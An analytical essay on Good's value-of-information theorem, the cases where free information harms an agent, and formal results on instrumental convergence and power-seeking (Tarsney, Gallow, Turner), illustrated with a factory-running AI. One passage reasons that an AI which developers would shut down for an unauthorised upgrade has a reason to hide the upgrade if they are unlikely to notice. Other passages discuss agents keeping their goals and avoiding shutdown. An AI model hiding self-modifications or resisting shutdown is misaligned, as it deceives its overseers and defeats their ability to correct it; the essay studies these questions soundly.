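3. **Its goals and competence survive.** An upgrade that let the AI recognise sound wire every time would be worth 2. If the upgrade also had a one-in-four chance of leaving the AI unable to run the factory, so that it got nothing, the expected utility would be 0.75 × 8 = 6, and the whole gain would be gone. A change of goal, the danger Omohundro warned about, could be worse still.

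4. **Nobody else reacts to it.** If the usual supplier learns that the AI is testing a rival's wire and raises its price, the usual wire may pay only 4. The 80% test then leads to an average of 8 and 4, which is 6, so the AI gains nothing from it.

5. **The agent uses it correctly.** Suppose the test is 55% accurate but the AI believes it is 80% accurate. After a favourable result the AI buys the new wire, expecting 8, but gets only 5.5 on average. Its overall average is 5.75, which is worse than not testing. Good assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and choose well afterwards, and also that it is certain of this in advance.

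According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Bayesian lore holds that every apparent exception to Good's theorem hides a cost of learning. This fits the first condition naturally, and perhaps the second. It fits less well with an agent that misreads its evidence, which loses because of its own mistake even if the information was free. For an agent that otherwise fits Good's assumptions, it is more accurate to say that any good reason to refuse an enhancement must come from a breach of at least one of the five conditions. The limits of the argument for self-improvement are all breaches of this kind. For example, an agent that has almost met its goal has so little left to gain that a tiny cost is enough to outweigh the benefit of information, though free information still does it no harm.

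If an enhancement meets all five conditions, whether the agent chooses it depends almost entirely on whether it is useful. A free enhancement takes nothing from the AI's budget for wire, so the AI gives up nothing to get it. Even then, Good's theorem allows the gain to be zero, in which case the AI has no reason to take the enhancement or refuse it.

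## When knowing or understanding more does harm

Philosophers and economists have described many cases in which an agent does better by refusing free information. In each case, the agent or its situation differs from what Good's proof assumes, so none of them shows a mistake in the proof. The cases apply to better reasoning as well as to new evidence.

### When others know what the agent knows

Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 tonnes of corn if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, and a second farmer will harvest the reverse. Wet and dry summers are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the corn they end up with, so both are risk-averse, meaning that losing a tonne hurts them more than gaining one helps. In spring they agree to split whatever grows, so each gets 50 tonnes in any weather, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.1.

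Now suppose a perfect forecast comes out before the farmers make the agreement. The farmer who is going to have corn no longer has any reason to share it. Before the forecast, each farmer has an even chance of ending up with 100 tonnes or none, so their expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Sharing would have given each of them 50 tonnes, with a utility of √50 ≈ 7.1. The forecast is free and always right, but its value to each farmer is about −2.1. Each would give up as much as 25 of their 50 tonnes to prevent the forecast, since √25 = 5.

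The general point comes from *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971), which argued that a community of risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. If the farmers sign their agreement first, the forecast does no harm. It might even help on balance if they could use it to plant a better crop. *The Two Faces of Information*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes the same trade-off. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to share risks, so it can be undesirable even if it costs nothing.

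The harm arises because everyone learns the news. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, a trader owns claims to 200 units of corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 if the other does. If he alone learns that the first state will occur, he can trade his claims on the second for more claims on the first at the old prices and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and he keeps his 200. Hirshleifer pointed out that the private gain comes at the expense of other traders. An agent may therefore have a strong reason to get better at prediction even when its predictions produce nothing useful to anyone else.

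An agent's ability can also ruin a deal if the other party knows about it. Suppose the AI in charge of the paperclip factory wants to sell an old machine that is equally likely to be good or faulty. A good machine is worth 6 to the factory and 10 to the buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to either. If neither side knows which it is, they can agree on a price of 4, because the machine is worth an average of 3 to the factory and 5 to the buyer.

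The AI can test the machine for free. If it tests secretly, it sells a faulty machine for 4 and keeps a good one. But a buyer who knows about the test will realise that only a faulty machine would be on sale at that price. The AI would sell a good machine only for 6 or more, and it would sell a faulty one at 6 too. The buyer would then be paying at least 6 for something worth 5 on average, so the deal falls through.

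| | Factory's expected payoff | Buyer's expected payoff | Value of the test to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 4 | 1 | – |
| Secret test | 5 | −2 | +1 |
| Test the buyer knows about | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Test whose result the AI can prove (a good machine sells for 8) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Even without a test, the deal also falls through if an upgrade lets the AI diagnose the machine from its maintenance records and the buyer hears about the upgrade. The AI then loses 1 because it became better at maintenance.

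Both cases violate the condition that nobody else reacts. Even then, the agent does not always have a reason to stay ignorant, because it may be able to trade before it learns, prove what it has learned, or hide its new ability. The exception is serious when the agent can do none of these.

### Agents that follow a different rule

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, for agents that care more about the worse outcomes of a gamble. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent uses a smaller weight, such as the square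 of the probability.

Paying to avoid free evidence can be rational by an agent's own standards. Suppose someone will draw a number from 1 to 100, and the agent must choose between two prizes.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |

Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The safe option is worth 1. If the agent squares probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 for the 99% chance of at least $1 million, plus 0.1² × 1 for the 10% chance of getting $5 million, which adds 1 more unit of utility. The total is 0.9901, so the agent prefers the safe option.

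Now the agent can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, the gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent will take it. An agent that looks first will therefore end up with the gamble it has just rejected, which pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. It should pay any price worth less than 0.0099 not to look. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities values the gamble at 1.09 and takes it whether or not it looks first.

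The options come from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer the safe $1 million here, but if numbers 12 to 100 pay nothing, they would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, but the agent with squared probabilities does, because it values the first chance at 0.02 and the second at about 0.012. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow use the puzzle to argue that Good's theorem depends on a disputed principle called Independence. Under this principle, when two options have the same result in some event, that result should make no difference to the choice between them.

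On one reading, the rule is at fault, because a bookie could charge the agent $1 to withhold the evidence, and the agent would be paying for a safe option it could have had for free. Critics reply that no such bookies exist, or that the agent could never really have had the safe option for free, since it knew it would switch to the gamble after seeing the evidence. Others hold that rationality applies to an agent at each moment, so a series of rational choices may still work out badly.

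The other reading is that Good's theorem does not hold as a rule for everyone. Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants both high incomes and equality. If it picks the best tax system for each state separately, it may increase inequality between the states. Similarly, an agent that makes the best choice after each finding may end up with a riskier spread of results than it wanted. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the prospect of helpful evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further, arguing that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs.

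Good's theorem cannot settle the dispute, because its proof assumes the principle that the cautious agent rejects. But looking harms the agent only because it cannot commit in advance to the safe option it originally chose. The case is a weaker exception for artificial agents, since a program may be able to make its later choices follow a plan.

#### Uncertainty without a single number

An agent may also be unwilling to give each possibility an exact probability. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and offers the factory's AI a ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if the coin landed heads. The ticket's expected profit is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. The AI also knows nothing about a foreign supplier, so it accepts every probability from 0 to 1 that the supplier is solvent as reasonable. It judges any bet by the least favourable probability it considers reasonable.

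A messenger who knows both facts offers to say whether they "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and the supplier is solvent, or it landed tails and the supplier is bankrupt. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the supplier is solvent, which could be anything. If they do not match, it becomes the probability that the supplier is bankrupt, which is just as unclear. Either way, the AI's least favourable probability of heads is now 0, so it refuses the ticket and gets nothing. It should therefore pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the messenger's answer.

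Statisticians call it dilation when a piece of information makes an agent more uncertain, whatever the information turns out to be. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* that an agent that represents its uncertainty by a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information relevant to its task.

A defender of Good can blame the AI's rule here too. The messenger's answer would do no harm if the AI assigned a single probability, say 50%, to the supplier being solvent. But the AI would then be claiming knowledge it doesn't have, which is why some people prefer sets of probabilities. Ahmed and Salow note that some ways of choosing with such sets may preserve a weaker version of Good's theorem, so the harm comes partly from the rule for choosing and not only from the uncertainty.

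### Looking that changes or blurs the facts

Good also assumed that looking does not affect whatever the agent's success depends on. Someone who cannot sleep may learn without effort that it is four in the morning, and knowing this may keep them awake until six. They can no longer lie there without knowing the time, which violates the condition that the old behaviour remains available.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which looking changes nothing but still misleads the agent. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. A quick glance tells the observer where the hand is to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54.

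Before looking, the observer can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents, pays $1 and has a 50% chance of winning, so the observer should refuse both. If the observer looks while the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so the bet on even seems to have a 67% chance of winning. The observer buys it and loses 60 cents. The same happens at every position, because the neighbours of an odd number are even and the neighbours of an even number are odd. The observer can work this out beforehand and should refuse to look.

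One objection is that an observer who knows how the clock works should conclude that the hand is at 53, because only that position leaves open exactly 52, 53 and 54. Ahmed and Salow answer that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have. The observer has a blurred impression of the hand and cannot tell precisely which positions the impression rules out. An agent can also act on its beliefs without knowing what they are. In an ancient example, a dog sniffs two of three paths, finds no scent and sensibly runs down the third, even if it has no idea that it believes anything.

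A better objection is that the observer would not treat the three positions as equally likely. If a glance made the true position 80% likely and its neighbours 10% each, the observer would bet correctly and gain by looking. Ahmed and Salow accept this but show that whenever each neighbour gets more than 25%, the bets can be priced so that looking does harm again. They conclude that Good's theorem depends on how observation works, and so is less obvious than it seems. They do not claim that human eyesight works as it does in the example.

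For an artificial agent, much depends on whether it can examine its own evidence. If the factory's AI has a camera that logs "between 52 and 54", the AI can read the log and infer that the hand is at 53. An agent whose impressions are spread across a neural network may not have a record it can read as easily.

#### Depending on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose safer advice, which they call Conditionality. An agent should make what it does depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so at no loss. The agent chooses from all the possible rules for responding to the answer, including rules that ignore it. Its original options are therefore still available, so it cannot do worse by its own standards.

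In the earlier example, the AI can follow four possible rules for choosing between a new supplier's wire and its usual wire, given a test that is 80% accurate. Buying the new wire only after a favourable result is worth 7, always buying the usual wire is worth 6, always buying the new wire is worth 5, and buying the new wire only after an unfavourable result is worth 4. The AI can pick the first rule and program its purchasing software to follow it, without ever seeing the test result.

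Conditionality holds for the agent with squared probabilities, which can choose a rule of taking the safe option whatever the number is. It also holds for the clock, where the observer can choose a rule of never betting. Good's theorem follows from conditionality if the observation also gives the agent the exact answer to some question, and if an agent that learns the answer then makes the choice its best rule prescribes. The clock case fails the first condition, and the cautious gambler fails the second.

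Much of the case for cognitive enhancement rests on the value of making actions depend on the facts. A better sensor, program or model gives an agent more ways to do this, and the extra options cannot harm it if it can also fix in advance how it will use them. But an agent that simply learns more and then does whatever seems best is not guaranteed to do well.

### Information in unreliable hands

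Good assumed that the agent processes its evidence correctly. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing how forgetfulness, wishful thinking, stubbornness, failures of imagination and taking signals at face value can make information harmful.

Testing can harm an agent that forgets unfavourable results. Suppose the AI can repeat the 80% test on the new wire as often as it likes, for free, and that errors are independent between runs. It forgets unfavourable results and stops as soon as it gets a favourable one. Even brittle wire will eventually pass, so the AI always buys the new wire. It expects a payoff of 8 but gets 5 on average, less than the 6 it would have got without testing. An agent that remembered its results would treat one pass and one failure as cancelling out and go back to the usual wire.

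Starting assumptions can do similar harm even when the agent reasons correctly from them. Grünwald and Halpern also consider an agent that begins with a noninformative prior, a set of starting probabilities meant to favour no possibility over another. They find that, for certain prediction tasks with small samples, the agent can predict worse by using the data than by ignoring them. The prior is at fault, but an agent with little experience may have no better one.

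Institutions sometimes withhold information for this reason. US courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury deciding guilt, and in a double-blind experiment neither the participants nor the researchers who deal with them know who got the real treatment. A perfect reasoner could in theory weigh a past conviction correctly, but ordinary jurors may give it far too much weight.

An agent that knows about its bias can often correct for it. If the AI knows that it forgets failed tests, it can write them down. An agent has good reason to refuse information only if it knows about the bias but cannot correct it. If it does not know about the bias, it will look at the information anyway and end up worse off. Misuse of information is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that better information is useful than to the claim that agents will pursue it. The risk of misuse also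 gives a flawed reasoner more incentive to improve its reasoning, provided the improvement works.

### People who would rather not know

Some people care about not knowing for its own sake, or for the sake of a feeling that knowledge would destroy. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), the psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero define deliberate ignorance as choosing not to know the answer to a question that matters to you, even though the answer is freely available. Partly drawing on work by Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, they distinguish four motives. People may want to avoid painful news, keep up suspense, be fair, or gain a strategic advantage. A pedestrian who stares at a phone, for example, gains a strategic advantage by leaving it to everybody else to avoid a collision.

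Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population in characteristics such as age and gender. In Germany, interviewers asked people at home whether they would want to know about several future events.

| Question (Germany) | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% |
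| When you will die | 87.7% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |

Across the two countries, 40% to 70% of participants also preferred not to know about pleasant or suspenseful matters, such as the sex of an unborn child or the result of a recorded football match they were about to watch. Only 1% wanted to know everything they were asked about.

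These rates do not show how often people refuse information in general, because the researchers chose questions that seemed likely to produce deliberate ignorance and left out others, such as whether participants would want to know next week's winning lottery numbers. The questions were also hypothetical, since nobody could tell the participants when they would die. Refusal seems to be less common when the information is real. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite studies in which about 10% of Canadian adults with a family history of Huntington's disease declined a predictive test, and 20% of Malawian adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results even when researchers offered them money.

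Their explanation is that people try to avoid the largest regret they can imagine. Suppose someone would lose 50 in life satisfaction by learning they will die early, gain 20 by learning they will live long, and gain or lose nothing by learning they will live to an average age. The largest regret from knowing is 50, while the largest from not knowing is 20, so this person would rather not know. An expected utility maximiser would also consider the probabilities. If the chance of an early death were 10%, that of a long life 40% and that of an average one 50%, knowing would change life satisfaction by an average of −5 + 8 + 0 = 3, so the maximiser would choose to know.

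If the chance of an early death were 30% and that of a long life 30%, however, the average would be −15 + 6 = −9, and even the maximiser would refuse. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the information is free. The agent cares about its own state of mind as well as about events, so the news can harm it even if nobody charges for it.

### Which exceptions a capable artificial agent would face

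Becoming more capable does not free an artificial agent from other people's reactions, and may even give them more reason to watch it and refuse deals with it. If developers would shut an AI down on discovering an unauthorised upgrade, the AI is in a similar position to the seller whose buyer walks away, but has much more to lose. It therefore has a reason to forgo the upgrade if the developers are likely to notice, and to hide it if they are not.

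Misuse of information should also matter for any real agent, since all of them have limited reasoning. It should matter less as reasoning improves, though a capable agent can still misuse evidence about a subject it does not understand. The unmarked clock is a narrower problem that arises only for an agent that cannot tell precisely what its own evidence is.

The cases involving squared probabilities and sets of probabilities depend on the agent's decision rule. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to end up maximising expected utility, and if he was right, these exceptions would become rarer. But an agent with a different rule may not see that rule as a flaw, so it might keep it and look for a way to commit itself to its plans.

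Whether an agent has a reason to avoid knowledge depends on what it wants. An agent that only wants to calculate pi has no feelings to protect or suspense to enjoy, so the risk of painful or spoiling news gives it no reason to refuse an upgrade. But developers could build a factory AI that values not knowing certain things, such as the contents of workers' private messages. It would then have a reason to refuse a program that reads them, but it could still want faster servers.

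## What "almost any goal" means and how much has been proved

Good's theorem takes an agent's utilities as given. Omohundro and Bostrom consider agents whose goals are unknown and claim that almost all of them would have reason to improve their own cognition. Since there are infinitely many possible goals, it is not obvious what "almost all" means.

Counting goals can't show that almost all of them favour cognitive improvement. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. For example, an AI that wants to run a paperclip factory with exactly the mind it has now has a reason to refuse an upgrade, and that goal has endless variations.

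Philosophers therefore imagine drawing an agent's utility function at random and ask how likely that agent is to choose the enhancement. The answer depends on how they set up the draw and what they allow the agent to care about.

### Drawing a goal at random

Tarsney starts with a finite list of at least three possible outcomes and randomly draws a utility between 0 and 1 for each. He puts three conditions on the draw, which together express ignorance about what the agent wants.

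Suppose a machine in the factory can make clips, staples or pins. The random draw of the agent's utilities must be symmetric, so an agent that values clips at 0.9, staples at 0.2 and pins at 0.1 is as likely as one with the same numbers in any other order. The draw must also be regular, meaning it rules out no range of utilities in advance. And there must be no chance that the agent values all the outcomes equally, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

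Tarsney's results hold for every draw that meets the three conditions, so nobody has to decide how common each kind of goal is. He does not assume that every utility function is equally likely, or that the agent's liking for clips is unrelated to its liking for staples.

### What the agent can bring about

Tarsney describes the agent's situation as a decision tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance decides something. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives a probability for each outcome. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when the set of lotteries its possible strategies can produce is larger.

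Suppose the machine has three unlabelled buttons, one for each product. The AI can press only one and doesn't know which is which. However it chooses, it gets each product with probability 1/3, so it can attain only one lottery. If a free upgrade let it work out the wiring from the machine's manual, it could get any product for certain, or any lottery over the products by randomising.

Tarsney then compares two options at a time. An option of a certain kind is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

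### Two positive results

By Proposition 1, if one option offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Suppose one of the three buttons is already labeled "clips", and the upgrade would tell the AI which of the other two makes staples. By symmetry, a random agent has a 1/3 chance of liking clips best. An agent that likes clips best gains nothing from the upgrade and decides by a coin toss. Ignoring ties between products, every other agent gains from the upgrade and takes it, so the chance that a random agent takes it is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

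The proof works the same way. No agent does worse with the larger set, because it can still choose anything in the smaller one. Agents that gain nothing split evenly between the two sets, so Tarsney only has to show that some agents gain. An agent can always randomise between two strategies, so the smaller set has no dents or gaps, and a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate it from any lottery found only in the larger set. Expected utility rises steadily in one direction across the space of lotteries, so some utility function ranks that extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and regularity gives them a probability above zero.

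By Proposition 2, if every lottery in the smaller set lies inside the larger set, and not on its edge, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. The agent's best lottery in the smaller set then has room around it, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This makes the agent better off unless it values all the outcomes equally, which the draw excludes.

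An imperfect upgrade can also have this effect. Suppose again that none of the buttons has a label, and that the upgrade lets the AI find the button it wants half the time. Otherwise, it is equally likely to get either of the other two products. If it values the products at 1, 0.4 and 0.1, the upgrade raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625. The gain is always a quarter of the difference between the utility of the favourite product and the average utility of all three, so the upgrade benefits every agent that prefers some of the products to others.

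Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as gathering information when it helps an agent get more out of evidence it already has. As in Good's proof, the agent can ignore what it learns, so free information never removes a lottery it could already choose. This guarantees only weak convergence. Whether the stronger results apply depends on what the information lets the agent do. Tarsney also assumes the agent is certain that its utilities will not change and that it will keep choosing well, which is a strong assumption about an agent that is altering its own mind.

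### Accepting some risk

If an upgrade meets the condition of Proposition 2, any agent with a preference will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Suppose the half-reliable upgrade might fail and leave the machine making only the AI's least favourite product. An AI with utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 should accept a risk of up to about 24%. An agent that likes one product and is indifferent between the others should accept up to 1 in 3. One that dislikes a single product and likes the other two equally should accept only up to 1 in 9, because it already had a good chance of getting something it wanted. Every agent that prefers some products to others should therefore accept any risk below 1 in 9.

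The condition of Proposition 1 supports a much weaker claim. When the clips button already has a label, an agent that likes clips best gains nothing from the upgrade and should accept no risk to get it.

### Upgrades that open some options and close others

Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve a trade-off, so one option rarely offers everything the other does and more. He compares the theorems to results about infinitely repeated games, which can be informative even though no real game lasts forever.

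Tarsney also tries a looser comparison, in which one set of lotteries counts as larger if it contains a copy of the other with the outcomes relabelled. Suppose an AI can make clips for certain, but an upgrade would let it make either staples or pins and never clips again. If we relabel clips as staples, the upgraded set contains the old one. A random agent is then at least as likely to upgrade as not, and here the probability is 2/3. But an agent that most wants clips still does better without the upgrade. To guarantee that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set, he needs a relabelled copy of the smaller set to lie strictly inside the larger one.

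Even the looser comparison leaves many options unranked. For example, an agent might face four outcomes and have two possible upgrades. A better fault detector lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A better planner lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility with the fault detector | Expected utility with the planner |
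|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent is more likely to choose the fault detector if the draw mostly produces easily pleased agents, and the planner if it mostly produces agents that are hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions allow both kinds of draw. Using a general version of this example, he proves that no ranking of all possible situations can be convergent in his sense. An observer must know something about an agent's goals to predict which upgrade it will choose.

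Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent can get nearly everything it might want, so the trade-offs matter less. Bostrom's special case, in which an agent might become the first superintelligence, is similar. Tarsney thinks the results may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, with many powerful parties, where seeking power usually brings great risks.

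### Gallow's even odds

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he lets the agent care about what it does as well as how things turn out. In Tarsney's examples, the agent cares only about how things turn out. Gallow's outcomes include everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, so "clips, after an upgrade" and "clips, without one" are different outcomes. He does this to allow for an agent that prefers not to take time away from calculating pi to upgrade itself.

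Gallow assumes that the agent's utility has the same average for every outcome, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. He proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more actions, the odds can differ, and he finds three biases.

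- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one action has a certain result and two others each have two equally likely results. If the utilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the certain action has about a 37% chance of being the best and the others about 32% each. The agent may love or hate a certain result, whereas a gamble averages out.
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Keeping them gives it two chances of a good outcome. If all three values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.
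- **Having more choices later.** If an agent can take the first of five prizes now or wait and choose from the other four, it will wait with probability 4/5.

The last of these is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, choose again. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

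He concludes that we should give an agent no better than even odds of choosing to enhance its own cognition. An agent cannot know in advance what it will choose once it is smarter, so choosing enhancement may leave more to chance, which would make that choice somewhat less likely.

### Does the model include an upgrade?

An online commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of his models contained an action resembling cognitive enhancement or the other goals on Bostrom's list. The commenter proposed an agent that makes a million small changes to the world and can use its first step to get technology that makes every later change ten times larger. Surely, the commenter argued, most random agents would start with the technology.

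Gallow replied that he had tried to prove things about every decision, not a particular one. He saw two competing biases in this case. More plans begin with the technology, which favours choosing it, but those plans leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias was stronger.

The commenter replied that the even odds apply to two complete plans, while the claim about enhancement is about the first step. Even if any two plans had equal odds when compared on their own, almost all the best plans could begin with the technology.

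This answer seems right, and the three-button machine shows why. Suppose that Gallow's outcomes record the product and whether the AI upgraded itself, and that all six utilities come from the same normal distribution. A plan such as "upgrade, then make staples" is exactly as likely to be better than refusing the upgrade as it is to be worse. But an agent that upgrades can make whichever product it likes best, so it has three such plans. The probability that a random agent takes the free upgrade is then as follows.

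| Upgrade | Agent cares only about the product | Agent may also care about upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right button half the time | 100% | 60% |
| Always finds the right button | 100% | 81% |

Gallow's assumptions therefore make an agent more likely than not to choose this enhancement, but not certain to, because it may dislike being upgraded. The figures would be closer to 100% if the agent cared mainly about the product, and another commenter thought we should expect an agent to value similar outcomes similarly. Gallow's model instead treats how much an agent likes staples after an upgrade as unrelated to how much it likes them without one.

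His worry about chance still applies to upgrades with less predictable results. The AI in this example knows exactly how reliable it will be after the upgrade, but real agents usually don't.

### Two earlier theorems

In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a formal model of convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney, who counts it among the "power-seeking theorems", explains that the agent in the model allocates resources among regions of the world, with fixed rules for how each region changes and how resources produce more resources. The model applies to cognition only if some of those resources, such as computers, improve the agent's thinking.

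Thorstad sets out an argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could expect to do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might have. They prove that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most ways of rearranging the rewards. "Most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour the first state as favour the second. Moving towards states with more options therefore tends to be the best policy. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Most rearrangements favour entering a room, because each room has several states to move between and shutdown has only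 one.

This theorem doesn't cover cognitive improvement either, because it describes agents that already follow the best policy, and thinking better would not improve their decisions. The model could represent an upgrade only as a state from which the agent can reach more states, and someone would have to show that upgrades have this effect.

Thorstad also shows that the theorem's result depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave, the theorem implies that counting sheep is better than going to the rooms for most goals. If we think a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we should also doubt conclusions about shutdown that rest on counting states.

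### Why a trained system is not a random draw

Developers choose an AI system's training data and the behaviour they reward, so its goals do not come from a symmetric draw. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents are random or close to it.

Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent is likely to do from what it would do under most rearrangements of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, if a system has learned to value human welfare, it is not just by luck that it lacks the opposite values.

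The objection is strongest against results that depend on counting goals. It matters less for Proposition 2, which covers every utility function that distinguishes between outcomes. If an upgrade requires no sacrifice and improves an agent's prospects in every direction, training cannot make the agent indifferent to the upgrade by changing which outcomes the agent prefers. But training could teach the agent to dislike changing itself, or to value staying within the limits its developers set. Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have such aversions. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should consider an aversion to power as likely as an attraction to it, which would leave the strict results intact. That reasoning may not apply to developers, who know something about the agents they train.

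### From a useful upgrade to a chosen one

Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization (a means would help agents achieve their goals) and Goal Pursuit (agents will seek that means) also applies to these theorems. Gallow makes a similar distinction and adds that we cannot assume enhancement will have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent, since what counts as a downside depends on what the agent wants.

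Gallow also warns that the claim about usefulness can become trivial. An ability to pursue one's ends is never bad to have if getting it requires no sacrifice, but the same is true of birthday candles. The comparison understates the value of cognitive enhancement, because candles add nothing for most agents, whereas the half-reliable upgrade strictly benefits every agent with a preference about what the machine makes.

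An agent with several goals can still fit Tarsney's model, since one utility function can give weight to profit, fairness and the law together. But these goals change which options are comparable. If the factory's AI can upgrade itself only by using stolen computers, every outcome it can reach after the upgrade includes a theft. It can no longer reach the outcomes that were available before, so neither proposition applies.

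On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes, or helps with, one of its goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore also needs an account of what promotion is. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither an account based on the probability of success nor one based on how well an action fits the goal supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions.

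Sharadin mainly disputes the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, and an ordinary cognitive upgrade need not involve acquiring that much. He also notes that some philosophers use a convergence claim about cognition to argue that we should believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps with almost any goal.

The claim that cognitive enhancement is useful for almost any goal holds up well if the enhancement takes no time or resources and leaves the agent's goals and options intact. The main exceptions are agents that gain nothing from it and agents that object to the enhancement itself. The claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to choose enhancement is much less secure, partly because Tarsney's results compare only two options. An agent that would choose an upgrade over doing nothing may still prefer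 to hire an expert or buy more wire, and no theorem discussed here shows how often it would. Tarsney thinks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But predicting whether an ordinary system will upgrade itself requires knowing how much time and resources the upgrade would take, what else the system could do, and what its training has taught it to care about.

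## How long a limited agent should think before it acts

Good's theorem applies to information that takes no time or other resources to obtain, but thinking takes time. Someone who compares flights for so long that the seats sell out has thought too much, even if every minute improved the comparison. A limited agent has to decide how long to think about each decision, and whether it would do better to improve the way it thinks.

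### From satisficing to type II rationality

Economists traditionally imagined a chooser with complete information about the options, perfect foresight and the ability to work out which option is best (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this figure homo economicus). Herbert Simon pointed out that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He studied agents that "satisfice", which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard.

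*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller booking a conference hotel who requires a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule saves a lot of effort, but the traveller may pass over an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely acceptable one at the top of the price range. The rule also doesn't say how high to set the standard. According to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Simon's work helped describe real decision-makers but gave no general account of how a limited agent ought to decide.

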